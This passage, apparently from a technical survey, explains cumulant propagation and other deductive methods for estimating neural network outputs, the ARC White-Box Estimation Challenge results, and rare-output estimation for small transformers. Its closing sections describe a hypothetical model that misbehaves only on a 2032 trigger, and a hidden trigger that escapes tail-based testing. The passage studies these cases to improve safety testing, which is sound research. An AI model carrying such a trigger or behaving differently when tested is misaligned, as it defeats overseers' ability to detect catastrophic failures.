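The terms with c₁ and c₂ disappear because the Gaussian already has the right mean and variance. In the hand-worked network, c₀ is the earlier estimate of 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ for ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 3). The coefficient c₃ is −αφ(α)/σ², or 0.0051, so the third-cumulant term adds 0.0051 × 0.218/6 = 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ and raises the estimate to 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. The fourth cumulant of |x| is 0.115 and c₄ is 0.028, so the fourth-cumulant term raises the estimate to 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. Together, the two terms reduce the error from a factor of 40 to a little over 2.

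Adding more terms does not bring the estimate steadily closer to the truth. The next large correction, which depends on κ₃², is 4.2 × 10⁻⁴, bigger than either of the first two. The full series doesn't converge here, because the right tail of |x| is too heavy for its variance. Wu and colleagues warn that the sums in their method may diverge when the activation function is not a polynomial, and they prove their error bounds only for polynomials. In a wide random network, the higher cumulants are much smaller than those of |x|, so a few terms can be enough.

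The same approach gives the cumulants of several outputs together. The general formula adds up terms that correspond to diagrams, in which cumulants of the totals link the units' Hermite coefficients. Only connected diagrams count. For three different units i, j and k, some of the largest terms are

c₁(i)c₁(j)c₁(k) κ(zᵢ, zⱼ, zₖ) + c₁(i)c₂(j)c₁(k) CᵢⱼCⱼₖ + two more like the second, with i or k in the middle.

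The first term carries forward an existing third-order cumulant. The other terms create new ones from covariances alone, so a layer's activations are not Gaussian even when its totals are exactly Gaussian.

An estimator has to cut these sums off, and where it does so depends on the width. For two units with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 1/16, the first term of the covariance series is 0.0156 and the second is 0.0003. For K = 2, Wu and colleagues therefore keep only the first. According to their analysis, using exact covariances between different units, as Kuang and Lin do, would hardly change the error in wide random networks. Exact covariances make a large difference in the hand-worked network, where the correlation is −1.

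### Units that appear twice

A unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the network gets wider. If z is a standard Gaussian, the first term of the series gives a variance of 0.25 for ReLU(z), and the first two give 0.330, compared with the true value of 0.341. An estimator that kept only the first term would underestimate every such variance by 27%, and these errors would not average out in the next layer. When the activations are uncorrelated, the variance of a new total is the sum of the old variances multiplied by squared weights, which are never negative, so every underestimate lowers it.

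The remedy is to calculate the variance as E[g(z)²] − E[g(z)]², using the exact formula for the average of ReLU squared. Wu and colleagues extend this idea to higher orders with power cumulants, which are cumulants of powers of different units, such as κ(hᵢ², hⱼ). Any cumulant that repeats a unit can be rewritten in terms of them. For instance,

κ(hᵢ, hᵢ, hⱼ) = κ(hᵢ², hⱼ) − 2κ(hᵢ)κ(hᵢ, hⱼ).

The estimator then takes Hermite expansions of g, g², g³ and so on. No cumulant on the right now repeats a unit, and the expansions can stop early without a large error.

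When K is odd, the algorithm needs a further adjustment. The cumulants of order K + 1 in which every unit appears an even number of times are larger than the rest, and too large to ignore. The algorithm needs only their total, called the full trace, because random weights have no preferred direction and mix all the units about equally.

The simplest case is K = 1, which Wu and colleagues call mean propagation. It tracks every unit's mean plus one extra number, the average variance across the layer. To get the variance of a new total, it multiplies this average by the sum of the squared incoming weights. This treats the units as uncorrelated with equal variances, so in the hand-worked network it reproduces the "As independent" row of the table. Without power cumulants and the extra trace, the error would stop shrinking as the width increased.

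For ReLU, the Hermite coefficients of g and its powers have explicit formulas. For tanh and GELU, Wu and colleagues compute them by evaluating the function at 100 fixed points and taking a weighted average. They concede that this is arguably not a mechanistic way to compute a one-dimensional integral, and do not resolve the issue.

### The cost of each order

A layer of n units has nᵏ cumulants of order k, counting every ordering of the units separately. At width 256, that is 65,536 covariances, about 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones. In the linear step, the estimator multiplies the array of order-k cumulants by the weight matrix once for each of its k indices. Each multiplication takes about nᵏ⁺¹ operations, so the basic algorithm needs on the order of nᴷ⁺¹L operations to carry cumulants up to order K through L hidden layers.

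Wu and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations for ReLU networks. The table gives the largest term of each count, then the sum of the two largest terms for a network of width 256 with four hidden layers.

| Highest order K | Basic algorithm | Factorised algorithm | Basic, example network | Factorised, example network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4n²L | same | 1.1 million | same |
| 2 | 7n³L | same | 480 million | same |
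| 3 | (7/3)n⁴L | 30n³L² | 57 billion | 11 billion |
| 4 | (5/4)n⁵L | 24n⁴L² | 9.3 trillion | 2.1 trillion |

For comparison, running the example network on a single input takes about 0.66 million operations, nearly all in its five matrix multiplications. The counts assume software that takes full advantage of the cumulants' symmetry and is more efficient than the paper's code.

The factorised algorithm gives the same estimate as the basic one but never writes out the largest array. For K = 3, it stores three matrices P, Q and R instead, and represents each third-order cumulant as a sum of products,

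κ(hᵢ, hⱼ, hₖ) = Σ PᵢₛQⱼₛRₖₛ, summed over s,

averaged over the possible orderings of i, j and k. This works because the new third-order cumulants that each layer creates already have such a form. The term CᵢⱼCⱼₖ, for example, is a product of two covariances that share the unit j. To pass the cumulants through the next linear step, the estimator multiplies P, Q and R by the weight matrix, which takes on the order of n³ operations per layer instead of n⁴ when the network is shallow.

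The drawback is that each layer adds 6n columns to the matrices, so after four layers of width 256 they have 6,144 columns each. Later layers therefore take more computation than earlier ones, and the total grows with L² instead of L. For a deep enough network, the factorised algorithm is the slower of the two. At width 256 and K = 3, this happens beyond about 27 hidden layers, judging by the two largest terms.

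Some versions of the algorithm fall between one order and the next. For odd K, an "augmented" version keeps more than the full trace of the cumulants of order K + 1, leaving out only the part that vanishes when one sums over any repeated pair of indices. It is more accurate than the basic version but takes longer.

### Earlier work, and a different kind of average

Most of these ideas are older than the interest in deductive estimation. Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton gave formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU with Gaussian input in 1999. Later researchers studied how noise in a network's input affects its output, or how to train Bayesian networks, whose weights are uncertain. To avoid the difficult covariances, many assumed that the units were independent, that the noise was small enough to treat the network as linear, or that every mean was zero. Wright and colleagues avoided these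 assumptions by using their series, and Kuang and Lin did so with exact formulas. Those formulas also cover residual layers, which add their input to the output of the activation function. The loop resembles assumed density filtering, a method of Bayesian inference that projects back to a Gaussian after every new measurement instead of after every layer.

Christiano and colleagues introduced cumulant propagation in 2022 for arithmetic circuits, which are networks of additions and multiplications. In the same year, Kirsten Fischer and colleagues explained how to use Hermite expansions to apply the idea to neural networks, although their implementation and error analysis stopped at covariances. The Alignment Research Center says the high-level algorithm in its 2026 paper is not new. The paper contributes a version that works at any order, including the treatment of repeated units, and an analysis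 of its error on wide random networks.

The methods described here apply an activation function to each unit separately. Kuang and Lin point out that their formulas don't cover softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions in a language model's attention layers, because each of its outputs depends on every score. They say that propagating a mean and covariance through softmax appears to be an open problem.

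Most of the large mathematical literature on wide random networks studies how the output for a fixed input varies when the weights are drawn at random. Here the weights are fixed, and the average is over inputs. Suppose the output of the hand-worked network were w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, with both weights drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The average over the random weights is 0 for any fixed input, so it gives no information about a particular network. If the weights are fixed instead, the average over inputs is 0.399(w₁ + w₂), and an estimator needs w₁ and w₂ to compute it. Physicists call an average over inputs with fixed weights "quenched" and one over the weights "annealed". Wu and colleagues do average over random weights when they measure performance, but only after their algorithm has made a separate estimate for each network.

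## Deductive estimates against sampling on random networks

Researchers have compared deductive estimates with sampling most thoroughly on random networks. In May 2026 ARC published a theorem and experiments, then ran a public contest that closed in October. Cumulant propagation was much more accurate than sampling for the same computation on wide, shallow networks, but refined forms of sampling did better on narrower networks with 32 layers.

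### A theorem for wide networks

Wu and colleagues study networks of width n whose weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n. This variance keeps the activations at about the same size in every layer, because a ReLU halves the average square of its input and the factor of 2 compensates. The estimator receives the weights and estimates each output's average over standard Gaussian inputs. They measure accuracy by the mean squared error, averaged over the random weights.

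Wu and colleagues' main theorem shows that, for networks of width n and any fixed number of layers, the factorised version of cumulant propagation reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in about n/ε² operations. Sampling needs about n²/ε², or n times as many. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions, although Wu and colleagues believe it extends to others. It also requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n² as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For looser tolerances, they prove only that the basic algorithm matches sampling.

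The factor of n comes from comparing operation counts. Tracking cumulants up to order K leaves a mean squared error of order 1/nᴷ. To match this, sampling needs about nᴷ runs of n² operations each, or nᴷ⁺² operations in total. The factorised algorithm needs about nᴷ operations when K is at least 3, so it is faster by a factor of n² at these tolerances. For a tolerance between 1/nᴷ⁻¹ and 1/nᴷ, however, the algorithm still has to use order K and is more accurate than necessary, so the speedup guaranteed for every tolerance is only a factor of n.

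This result holds in the limit of large width, so it doesn't show how wide a network has to be before the advantage appears.

### Experiments up to width 256

Wu and colleagues tested all versions of the algorithm on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. They tracked cumulants up to order 1, 2, 3 or 4 and repeated each test with five random seeds. They estimated the true averages from 2³⁴ samples, or about 17 billion. The variance-normalised error of these estimates is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, small enough to ignore in nearly any comparison.

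In networks of width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the factorised algorithms had about a thousandth of sampling's error for the same number of operations. With 4 hidden layers, their error was between a hundredth and a tenth of sampling's. With 8, the order-4 version was less accurate than sampling. Results for GELU and tanh, which are smoother than ReLU, were similar to those for ReLU.

Because there are stronger baselines than plain sampling, Wu and colleagues also tried quasi-Monte Carlo with scrambled Sobol sequences, a standard way to spread the input points evenly. It reduced the error by a factor of 1 to 10. That is far too little to match the deductive estimates at 2 hidden layers, but at 4 it could remove much of their advantage.

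As predicted, the error also shrank in proportion to 1/nᴷ once the width n was large. At small widths, raising K sometimes made the estimate worse. When Wu and colleagues removed the special treatment of repeated units, the error stopped shrinking with width, as their analysis predicted.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. In the current code, a small fraction of the operations takes up most of the running time. The counts are also based on more efficient software than the paper's code. Wu and colleagues expect a better implementation to fix the timing problem, but for now replacing sampling with their code would save less time than one would expect from the operation counts.

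### Why width helps deduction and depth hurts it

The deductive estimator is more accurate on wider networks because the totals in a wider layer are closer to Gaussian, so the cumulants it ignores are smaller. Sampling with N runs gives a variance-normalised error of 1/N at any width.

Estimates become less accurate with depth because each layer's approximation errors carry into the next layer's input. *A technique census of Phase 1*, the survey of contest entries, reports that an entrant called trim_qewas measured this on 32-layer networks and found that about 95% of the error at each step came from the previous step.

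Wu and colleagues conjecture that with L hidden layers, the variance-normalised error is at most

c_K (L/n)ᴷ,

where c_K depends only on K. We can combine this with the operation counts given earlier. For K of 3 or more, the factorised algorithm needs as many operations as a number of sampling runs proportional to nᴷ⁻²L. Dividing sampling's error with that many runs by the conjectured bound gives an advantage proportional to

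n² / Lᴷ⁺¹.

At order 3, doubling the width should therefore multiply the advantage by 4, and doubling the depth should divide it by 16. This roughly fits the drop from a factor of 1,000 with 2 hidden layers to between 10 and 100 with 4. At order 4, doubling the depth should divide the advantage by 32, which fits with order 4 being the first to fall behind at 8 layers. The census reports that in contest networks of width 256, the error grew as depth to the power 2.69 at order 3 and 4.13 at order 4. These powers are close to the conjectured 3 and 4, although the contest does not divide errors by the variance.

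Depth also makes sampling more accurate in absolute terms. As different inputs pass through a deep random ReLU network, their activations become more alike. In the first layer, a unit's output has a variance of about 0.68 across inputs. In the last layer of 32-layer contest networks, an entrant measured a variance of about 0.04, although the average squared activation stays near 1. The squared error of a sample average falls by the same factor of 17, so the squared error of a deductive estimate must fall by that factor too for it to remain as competitive with sampling.

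### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped that outsiders could improve its algorithms, which break down as networks get deeper. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited entries of any kind, including pure sampling, but ARC "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms for the problem to avoid black-box sampling entirely.

Each entry was a program that took a network's weights and estimated its average activations. The ranking was based on the last layer. A special library counted each program's operations, so faster hardware gave no advantage (AIcrowd, *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The organisers changed the networks twice (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026; *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

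| Round | Width n | Layers L | Operations allowed per network | Equivalent sampling runs | n²/L⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 65,000 | 16 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 65,000 | 1/16 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 65,500 | 16 |

The last column is the order-3 advantage calculated above, without its unknown constant. The same quantity is 256 for the 4-layer networks in ARC's paper and 4,096 for the 2-layer ones. By this measure, Phase 1 was 256 times less favourable to deduction than the other two rounds.

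An entry's score was its mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the allowed operations it used. Any fraction below 10% counted as 10%, so a method gained nothing by using fewer operations than that. Above 10%, the number of runs doesn't affect the score of plain sampling, because halving the runs doubles the error and halves the multiplier.

Prizes depended on a private re-run of the entries on new networks. AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries when Phase 2 opened in August, and a participant wrote under the announcement that the winners would be named on 15 November. The scores below come from the public leaderboard and entrants' write-ups, so they are unofficial.

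There are other reasons to treat them with some caution. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, one entrant pointed to a submission that used the same number of operations on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones, which suggests that its developers had tuned it to the public set. Another entrant admitted that their best score relied on a counting error that left some additions uncounted. Two entries at the top of the Phase 1 leaderboard had scores far below anything a published method could explain, and they disappeared when the organisers rescored the entries.

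### Phase 1: refined sampling comes out ahead

After the warm-up round, ARC said the best entries appeared to be variants of its own order-3 algorithm, combined with learned networks that took the cumulants as inputs. In Phase 1, however, AIcrowd reported that the best-performing methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". This is the closest thing to an official finding about methods, and participants' accounts agree with it.

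| Phase 1 method | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Deductive entry from Team Puffi | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Plain sampling, whole budget | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Evenly spread directions (Kerdock set) | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Kerdock set with an analytic correction, from Team Puffi | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Leading entry after rescoring, method unpublished | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

Part of the explanation is that deductive methods used either too little or too much computation for these rules. Covariance propagation requires two multiplications of n × n matrices per layer, about as many operations as 2n sampling runs. At width 256 that is 512 runs, less than 1% of the budget, but it was scored as if it used 10%, or about 6,500 runs. Carrying the full set of third-order cumulants through the network exactly would have used 1.4 to 3.4 times the whole budget, according to the census, and order 4 would have used on the order of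 a hundred times the budget.

*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* tried to fill this gap by keeping the order-3 calculation but replacing the fourth-order cumulants with a compressed approximation, built from at most four patterns and some coefficients fitted on other random networks. The census reports that its error was 77% lower than order 3's and 48% lower than order 4's, using about half the budget. The error was still almost eight times that of the best sets of input directions on the same networks. Team Puffi acknowledged that the score was poor and also submitted a sampling-based entry.

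### Choosing the directions

The most successful published entries ran the network on carefully chosen inputs. They relied on a property of ReLU networks without biases: multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The length and direction of a Gaussian input are independent, so

E[M(x)] = E[length of x] × E[M(u)],

where u is a random direction, written as a vector of length 1. The average length has an exact formula, about 15.98 in 256 dimensions, which leaves only an average over directions.

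Spreading points evenly over a sphere in 256 dimensions is a well-studied problem. In the plane, one solution takes the two coordinate axes and a second pair at 45° to them, which gives eight evenly spaced directions. In 256 dimensions, a Kerdock set extends this idea to 129 sets of 256 perpendicular axes, arranged so that any two axes from different sets meet at the same angle, about 86.4°. Counting both ends of each axis gives 129 × 256 × 2 = 66,048 directions.

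That is slightly more runs than the budget would normally allow, but entrants reduced the work by using fast matrix multiplication and skipping units that were almost never active. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) reported a score 4.2 times better than the plain sampling reference, partly because of the reduced computation. Team Puffi compared error alone and found that random Gaussian inputs gave 2.4 times the error of a Kerdock set, while Sobol points with their mirror images gave 1.4 times the error.

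Two entrants then proved that this kind of method has little room for improvement. For infinitely wide random ReLU networks, ely2sh showed that equally weighted sets of perpendicular axes give the smallest expected error exactly when every two sets have the Kerdock angle between them. The other entrant, kaileh57, showed that no fixed list of up to 66,048 directions with non-negative weights could reduce the expected error by more than about 0.023%. The entrants' measurements of the benefit of including the 129th set of axes, however, were inconsistent. Team Puffi put it at 19%, while ely2sh put it at 0.9%.

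An estimate from a Kerdock set is not deductive by the definition used earlier, because it uses the same directions for every network and the proofs concern the average error over random networks, not the structure of the individual network. The leading entry's error was about a fifth of the Kerdock entries' error, much lower than kaileh57's theorem allows for a fixed list of directions of that size. If the score is genuine, the method probably adapts to each network, but its developer had not published it when Phase 1 closed.

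### How good could the formulas get?

Deductive methods might have done badly in Phase 1 because nobody had found the right approximations. To test this, trim_qewas replaced one internal quantity of a deductive estimator with its true value, measured from a very large sample, and recorded how much the final estimate improved. That improvement is an upper limit on what any idea could gain by improving only that quantity.

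With the true means and covariances at every layer, the score was 5.5 × 10⁻⁸. The remaining error comes from treating the activations as Gaussian, as in the earlier example of |x|. Adding each unit's true third and fourth cumulants reduced the score to 8.2 × 10⁻⁹. The entrant keenanpepper made a similar measurement with a learned estimator. With true means and covariances, its squared error was 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, which would give a score of about 8 × 10⁻⁸ at the 10% minimum.

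jamesrahenry, the entrant who compiled the census, took these ceilings to mean that the whole class of analytic methods loses in Phase 1, because even the best one only tied for second place. But that ranking included entries that the organisers later removed. After the rescoring, the leading score was 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, so an estimator with perfect third and fourth cumulants would have been first by a factor of two. The measurements do show that better means and covariances would not have been enough to win. They don't show that deduction can't win at this depth, only that it would need accurate information about the shape of the distributions, which nobody could compute within the budget.

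Correcting one part of an estimator can also make its estimates worse. When trim_qewas put the true variances into a tuned estimator and left the rest alone, the result was 8.5 times worse, because the other constants had been tuned to compensate for the wrong variances. Similarly, in the twin prime estimate, an error in the density cancelled a missing correction for divisibility. Multiplying the Gaussian estimate by about 0.992 reduces its error roughly threefold, which is another sign of a hidden bias. Entrants found almost the same constant independently, but according to jamesrahenry nobody has derived it. Until someone does, the correction is inductive, since it assumes that new networks resemble the ones used to fit it.

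### Where the two approaches cross

To separate the effects of width and depth, jamesrahenry compared a simple analytic estimate with plain sampling on a grid of seven depths and five widths from 64 to 1,024. Both methods used the same number of operations, which meant 2n sampling runs at width n. At 12 layers the analytic estimate was more accurate at every width, in line with ARC's results. Sampling overtook it at a depth of:

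- less than 24 layers at width 64
- about 32 layers at width 256
- at least 48 layers at width 1,024

At the Phase 1 dimensions of width 256 and 32 layers, the median errors were almost equal, with a ratio of 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.38).

The conjectured error for order 2 predicts a similar pattern. It implies that the advantage over sampling is proportional to n/L², so the crossover depth should grow as the square root of the width. Given a crossover at 32 layers for width 256, this scaling puts it at 16 layers for width 64 and 64 layers for width 1,024, both consistent with the map.

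The crossover depends on the budget as well as the network. With 512 runs, sampling only ties with the analytic estimate at Phase 1 dimensions. With the 65,000 runs the contest allowed, sampling's error is about 127 times smaller, while the analytic estimate's error stays the same unless the estimate is taken to a higher order. In an experiment by trim_qewas with 64 times the contest's budget, the best combination of the two methods gave the analytic part a weight of zero. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any deductive method can match sampling when the width is fixed and the required error keeps shrinking, or when the number of layers keeps growing. Better versions of either method would also shift the crossover. Fitted corrections make the analytic estimate 5 to 10 times more accurate, according to the census, and evenly spread directions help sampling.

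### Phase 2 and combined estimates

For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep. AIcrowd explained that this was to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The change also made Kerdock sets harder to use, because a complete set in 1,024 dimensions has about 1.05 million directions, 16 times the number of runs the budget allowed.

*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a write-up of one entry, compares the two approaches on 100 of the new networks. Covariance propagation, the simplest competitive deductive method, used 2.4% of the budget and had a mean squared error of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶. A refined sampler with 4,038 runs used about 6% of the budget and had 2.65 times as much error.

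The entry itself combined the two estimates, with a weight of 0.75 on covariance propagation and 0.25 on sampling. This reduced the error by 25% compared with covariance propagation alone. If the two errors were uncorrelated, the combined error as a fraction of covariance propagation's would be

0.75² + 0.25² × 2.65 = 0.73.

The measured correlation of 0.038 raises this to 0.75. The correlation is probably low because one error comes mainly from the Gaussian approximation and the other from the random draw of inputs, but the write-up did not test this explanation. In Phase 1, Team Puffi had combined the methods differently, using an analytic estimate of the ninth layer's averages to correct the sampled averages at the output. This reduced the error by about 18% (95% confidence interval 8% to 26%).

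The 75/25 combination scored 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ in Phase 2, far behind the leading entries. Another team, which tracked third cumulants and a simplified version of the fourth, reported a squared error of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ using about a quarter of the budget. The refined sampler above would have an error of about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ with the whole budget, 31 times that team's error. On 10 September, the top entries on the public leaderboard had slightly lower errors than that team and used less computation, but it isn't possible to tell from their scores alone whether their methods were deductive.

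ARC's prediction fits the warm-up round and this part of Phase 2 better than it fits Phase 1. The prediction was about the best possible algorithm, and people had only a few months to search for one, so the Phase 1 leaderboard does not refute it. But the organisers chose the dimensions of Phase 2 to favour cumulant methods, so success there is weak evidence for the prediction at other dimensions. A deductive method that beat Kerdock directions at width 256 and 32 layers under the Phase 1 budget would be stronger evidence. According to the census, the published analytic estimators levelled off at a score of about 9 × 10⁻⁷, more than five times the Kerdock entry's score in the table.

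## Rare events and flat losses, where sampling gives no signal

Given enough computation, sampling always gives a usable estimate of a random network's average output. But when an event is rare enough, sampling nearly always estimates its probability as zero, and for some training objectives it doesn't show which way to change the weights. In both cases, a deductive estimate could be useful even if it were off by a factor of two.

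### Three conditions at once

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) illustrates the possible gain with a catastrophe detector, a program that flags catastrophic outputs. Suppose someone studies the detector's internals and finds that it flags an output only when three conditions all hold, and also learns from the structure of the model and the input distribution that the conditions are independent. If each holds with probability 10⁻⁶, a catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one, whereas ARC estimates that measuring the conditions separately would take about 3 × 10⁶ runs.

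A million runs per condition yield an average of one case for each condition, which is enough to estimate the product's order of magnitude at best. Reducing the error in the product to 10% requires about 300 million runs per condition, because the relative variances of the three measurements add up. Direct sampling would need 10²⁰ runs for the same accuracy.

The three probabilities come from samples, so only the multiplication is deductive. The whole saving comes from that multiplication, which is valid only if the conditions are independent. Each condition has a probability of about 10⁻⁶ in every row of this table, so the estimate is always about 10⁻¹⁸.

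| Relation between the conditions | True probability of a catastrophe | Estimate too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 |
| Two always occur together, the other is independent | 10⁻¹² | a million |
| One input in a billion meets all three, otherwise independent | 10⁻⁹ | a billion |
| All three always occur together | 10⁻⁶ | a trillion |

Sampling would not easily reveal the correlation in the third row. The correlation raises the probability of each condition by only 0.1%, and among inputs that meet one condition, only about one in a thousand meets the others. A tester would need about a billion runs to see one such case, so the evidence for independence has to come from the structure.

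Such correlations are quite plausible. Hilton imagines that the model set to misbehave in 2032 has three neurons that each detect a different detail, such as the president's name, and that it misbehaves only if all three fire. A genuine document from 2032 would set off all three at once. Hilton's proposal avoids this correlation by having the tester build the input distribution, filling in the president's name and the other details at random. If the tester draws the details separately, and each neuron responds only to its own detail, the neurons fire independently.

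### Rare outputs of small transformers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton tested estimators on three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, reads a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, for how likely it is to come next. The rare event was one particular token, such as "tree", getting the highest score.

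The inputs came from eight artificial distributions over strings of 21 to 34 tokens, including hexadecimal digits, fragments of Python code, and English or Spanish words in random order. Wu and Hilton drew each token independently. They developed their methods on four distributions and got similar results when they ran the finished versions on the other four.

To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They then selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the "true" values at that end of the range are uncertain by about 50%. The estimators had a budget of roughly 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

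Two of the four methods use importance sampling and differ in how they choose where to sample:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) makes a token more likely at a given position if, judging by the model's gradients, it tends to raise the target's score. It still draws each position independently.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through the possible inputs and spends more time where the target's score is high. This lets it find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

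The other two use activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's activations or scores and reads the probability off that distribution:

- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) records how far the target's score falls below the highest score, summarises these gaps by their mean and standard deviation, and uses a formula based on the tail of a Gaussian.
- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the activations just before the scores and splits each record into two parts, a component along one chosen direction and everything else. It presumes that the parts are independent and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real records into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and the estimate is the share of these in which the target wins. A sorting trick avoids going through all the pairs.

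QLD resembles the example with three conditions, but has two parts. If both parts contribute equally to a rare output of probability p, Wu calculates that the method needs around 1/√p samples instead of 1/p. For p = 10⁻⁹, that is about 32,000 samples instead of a billion. If the output depends on only one part, the method doesn't reduce the number of samples needed.

For a true probability p and an estimate q, the score was

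p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate. It punishes underestimates more heavily: an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. The table gives averages over the eight distributions. Its last column converts another of Wu's measures, the mean squared error of the logarithm, into a typical factor by which the estimates were wrong.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers | Typical error, four layers |
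|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess, in place of plain sampling | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | factor of 14 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | factor of 12 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | factor of 9 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | factor of 7 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | factor of 5 |

Extrapolation beat plain sampling, and importance sampling beat both. QLD had the best score on one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, Spanish words with the one-layer model. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the smallest model but worse on the largest, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

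The comparison slightly favoured importance sampling, because QLD used the same 65,536 runs for all 256 target tokens, while ITGIS and MHIS needed new runs for each one. All the methods also benefited from a correction that Wu and Hilton fitted on other target tokens from the same distribution, whose probabilities they already knew. Someone estimating the chance of a real catastrophe would not have known probabilities to fit a correction on, so their errors would probably be larger.

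Both extrapolation methods are partly inductive, because they estimate the distribution of activations or scores from samples. Only the last step, from that distribution to a probability, is deductive. Wu and Hilton also tried methods based on covariance propagation, but these did poorly because the activations were far from Gaussian. Importance sampling is inductive, although it uses gradients, which depend on the weights. Hilton acknowledges that the usual split between white-box methods, which look inside the model, and black-box ones is "a little bit arbitrary" here.

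So the study mainly tests one presumption of independence, applied at the end of the network. That presumption seems to have limited QLD's performance. With many more samples, QLD's score improved but levelled off at a value still worse than importance sampling's, and extra samples cannot correct a mistaken presumption. In the online discussion *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, a commenter who refers to "our agenda" calls the paper a negative result for ARC's approach, though not a conclusive one, which seems fair. Wu also warns against being impressed that the method beat plain sampling, which is a weak baseline.

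Wu argues for continuing with extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare output, which can be impossible. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with a 256-bit output. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would return zero. If we instead presume that the output behaves like 256 random bits, we immediately get a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. The transformers in the study evidently posed no search problem this hard, since importance sampling did not fail on them.

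### A rare-event test on random networks

In their 2026 paper on wide random networks, Wu and colleagues took networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3. They estimated it with order-3 cumulant propagation, which uses no samples, and compared the result with plain sampling at a similar number of operations (N = 5,695 runs).

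When p is below 1/N, here about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, plain sampling has a relative error above 100%, so always guessing zero would be more accurate. At probabilities 100 times lower, sampling has a relative error of about 1,000%, while cumulant propagation stayed under 30%. Sampling would need about 6 million runs to match that, more than a thousand times its budget. Cumulant propagation also did better than three other baselines until the probability fell to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

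The third cumulant matters more in the tail than near the centre, which helps to explain both the success and its limit. Suppose the last unit's total has mean 0, variance 1 and a small third cumulant of 0.05. With the Hermite formula given earlier, the estimated probability of exceeding 3 is

0.00135 + 0.0355 × 0.05/6 = 0.00165,

so the cumulant raises the Gaussian estimate by 22%. For a threshold of 5, the same cumulant raises it by 104%. Far enough out, the corrections become larger than the Gaussian estimate itself, and stopping after the third cumulant is no longer safe.

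These results are much better than those for transformers, but the problem was much easier. The inputs were Gaussian, the weights were random, and the event was a single number exceeding a threshold. In such a network, rare outputs are in the tail of the same smooth distribution as common ones. Training can produce a separate mechanism that is active only on rare inputs, and this test does not show whether cumulant propagation would detect one.

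### Extrapolating from the observed tail

If the tail is smooth, one can also extrapolate it from observations, without the weights. Jones and colleagues do this for language models. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model responds with some unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest of these probabilities tends to grow predictably with the number of queries. They extrapolate this growth to forecast the risk for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested.

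This approach makes two inductive assumptions, that untested queries resemble tested ones and that the trend continues beyond the data. Its practical advantages over deduction are that it needs no weights and works on full-size models with realistic queries. However, its accuracy depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. GLD also extrapolates from observed scores, using a formula based on a Gaussian, and did hardly better than a constant guess. Hilton explains that QLD came out of an earlier attempt to model the logits as Gaussian, which failed because the body of the distribution did not predict its tails. The forecasts can also be wrong if the test queries differ from real ones.

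A hidden trigger would break the trend without warning. Suppose that a model's danger score follows a standard Gaussian on ordinary inputs, that the model fails when the score exceeds 6, which has probability 10⁻⁹, and that one input in 10 million contains a trigger that always makes it fail. The true failure rate is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the rate that the Gaussian tail implies. A million test inputs have a 90% chance of containing no trigger, in which case even a perfect fit to the observed scores would give the wrong failure rate.

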